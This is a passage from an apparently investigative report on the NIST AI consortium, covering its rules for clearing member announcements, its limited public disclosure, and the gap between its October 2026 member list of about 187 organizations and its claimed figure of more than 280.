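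NIST has a fair reason to control some of this, because a company could otherwise put "NIST AI Consortium member" next to a product and let customers assume that NIST had tested it. But the disclaimer alone would deal with that. The fixed text also requires clearance for announcements that would mislead nobody, such as a member saying that it has lent two engineers to the documentation group.

If IBM signed the amendment, the rule could explain why it has not described its role since mid-2026, but not why it was silent in 2024, when other members publicized their participation.

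NIST itself is free to publish more. It repeated its 2023 promise of "open and transparent" work in a description of the consortium that predates the May announcement. But in its current call for members, it offers the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes only to members.

### The member list of October 2026

NIST's list of 20 October 2026 includes IBM, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has 190 entries, but the University at Albany, the University at Buffalo and Duquesne University each appear twice under different names, which leaves about 187 organizations.

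NIST's figure of "more than 280" organizations, which it repeated in May 2026, is about 50% higher. NIST has not explained the difference. It sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements, but it has not published who signed, who declined or whose agreement had already ended. The list also does not show which task groups each member has joined, and IBM had not announced a role in any by early December 2026.
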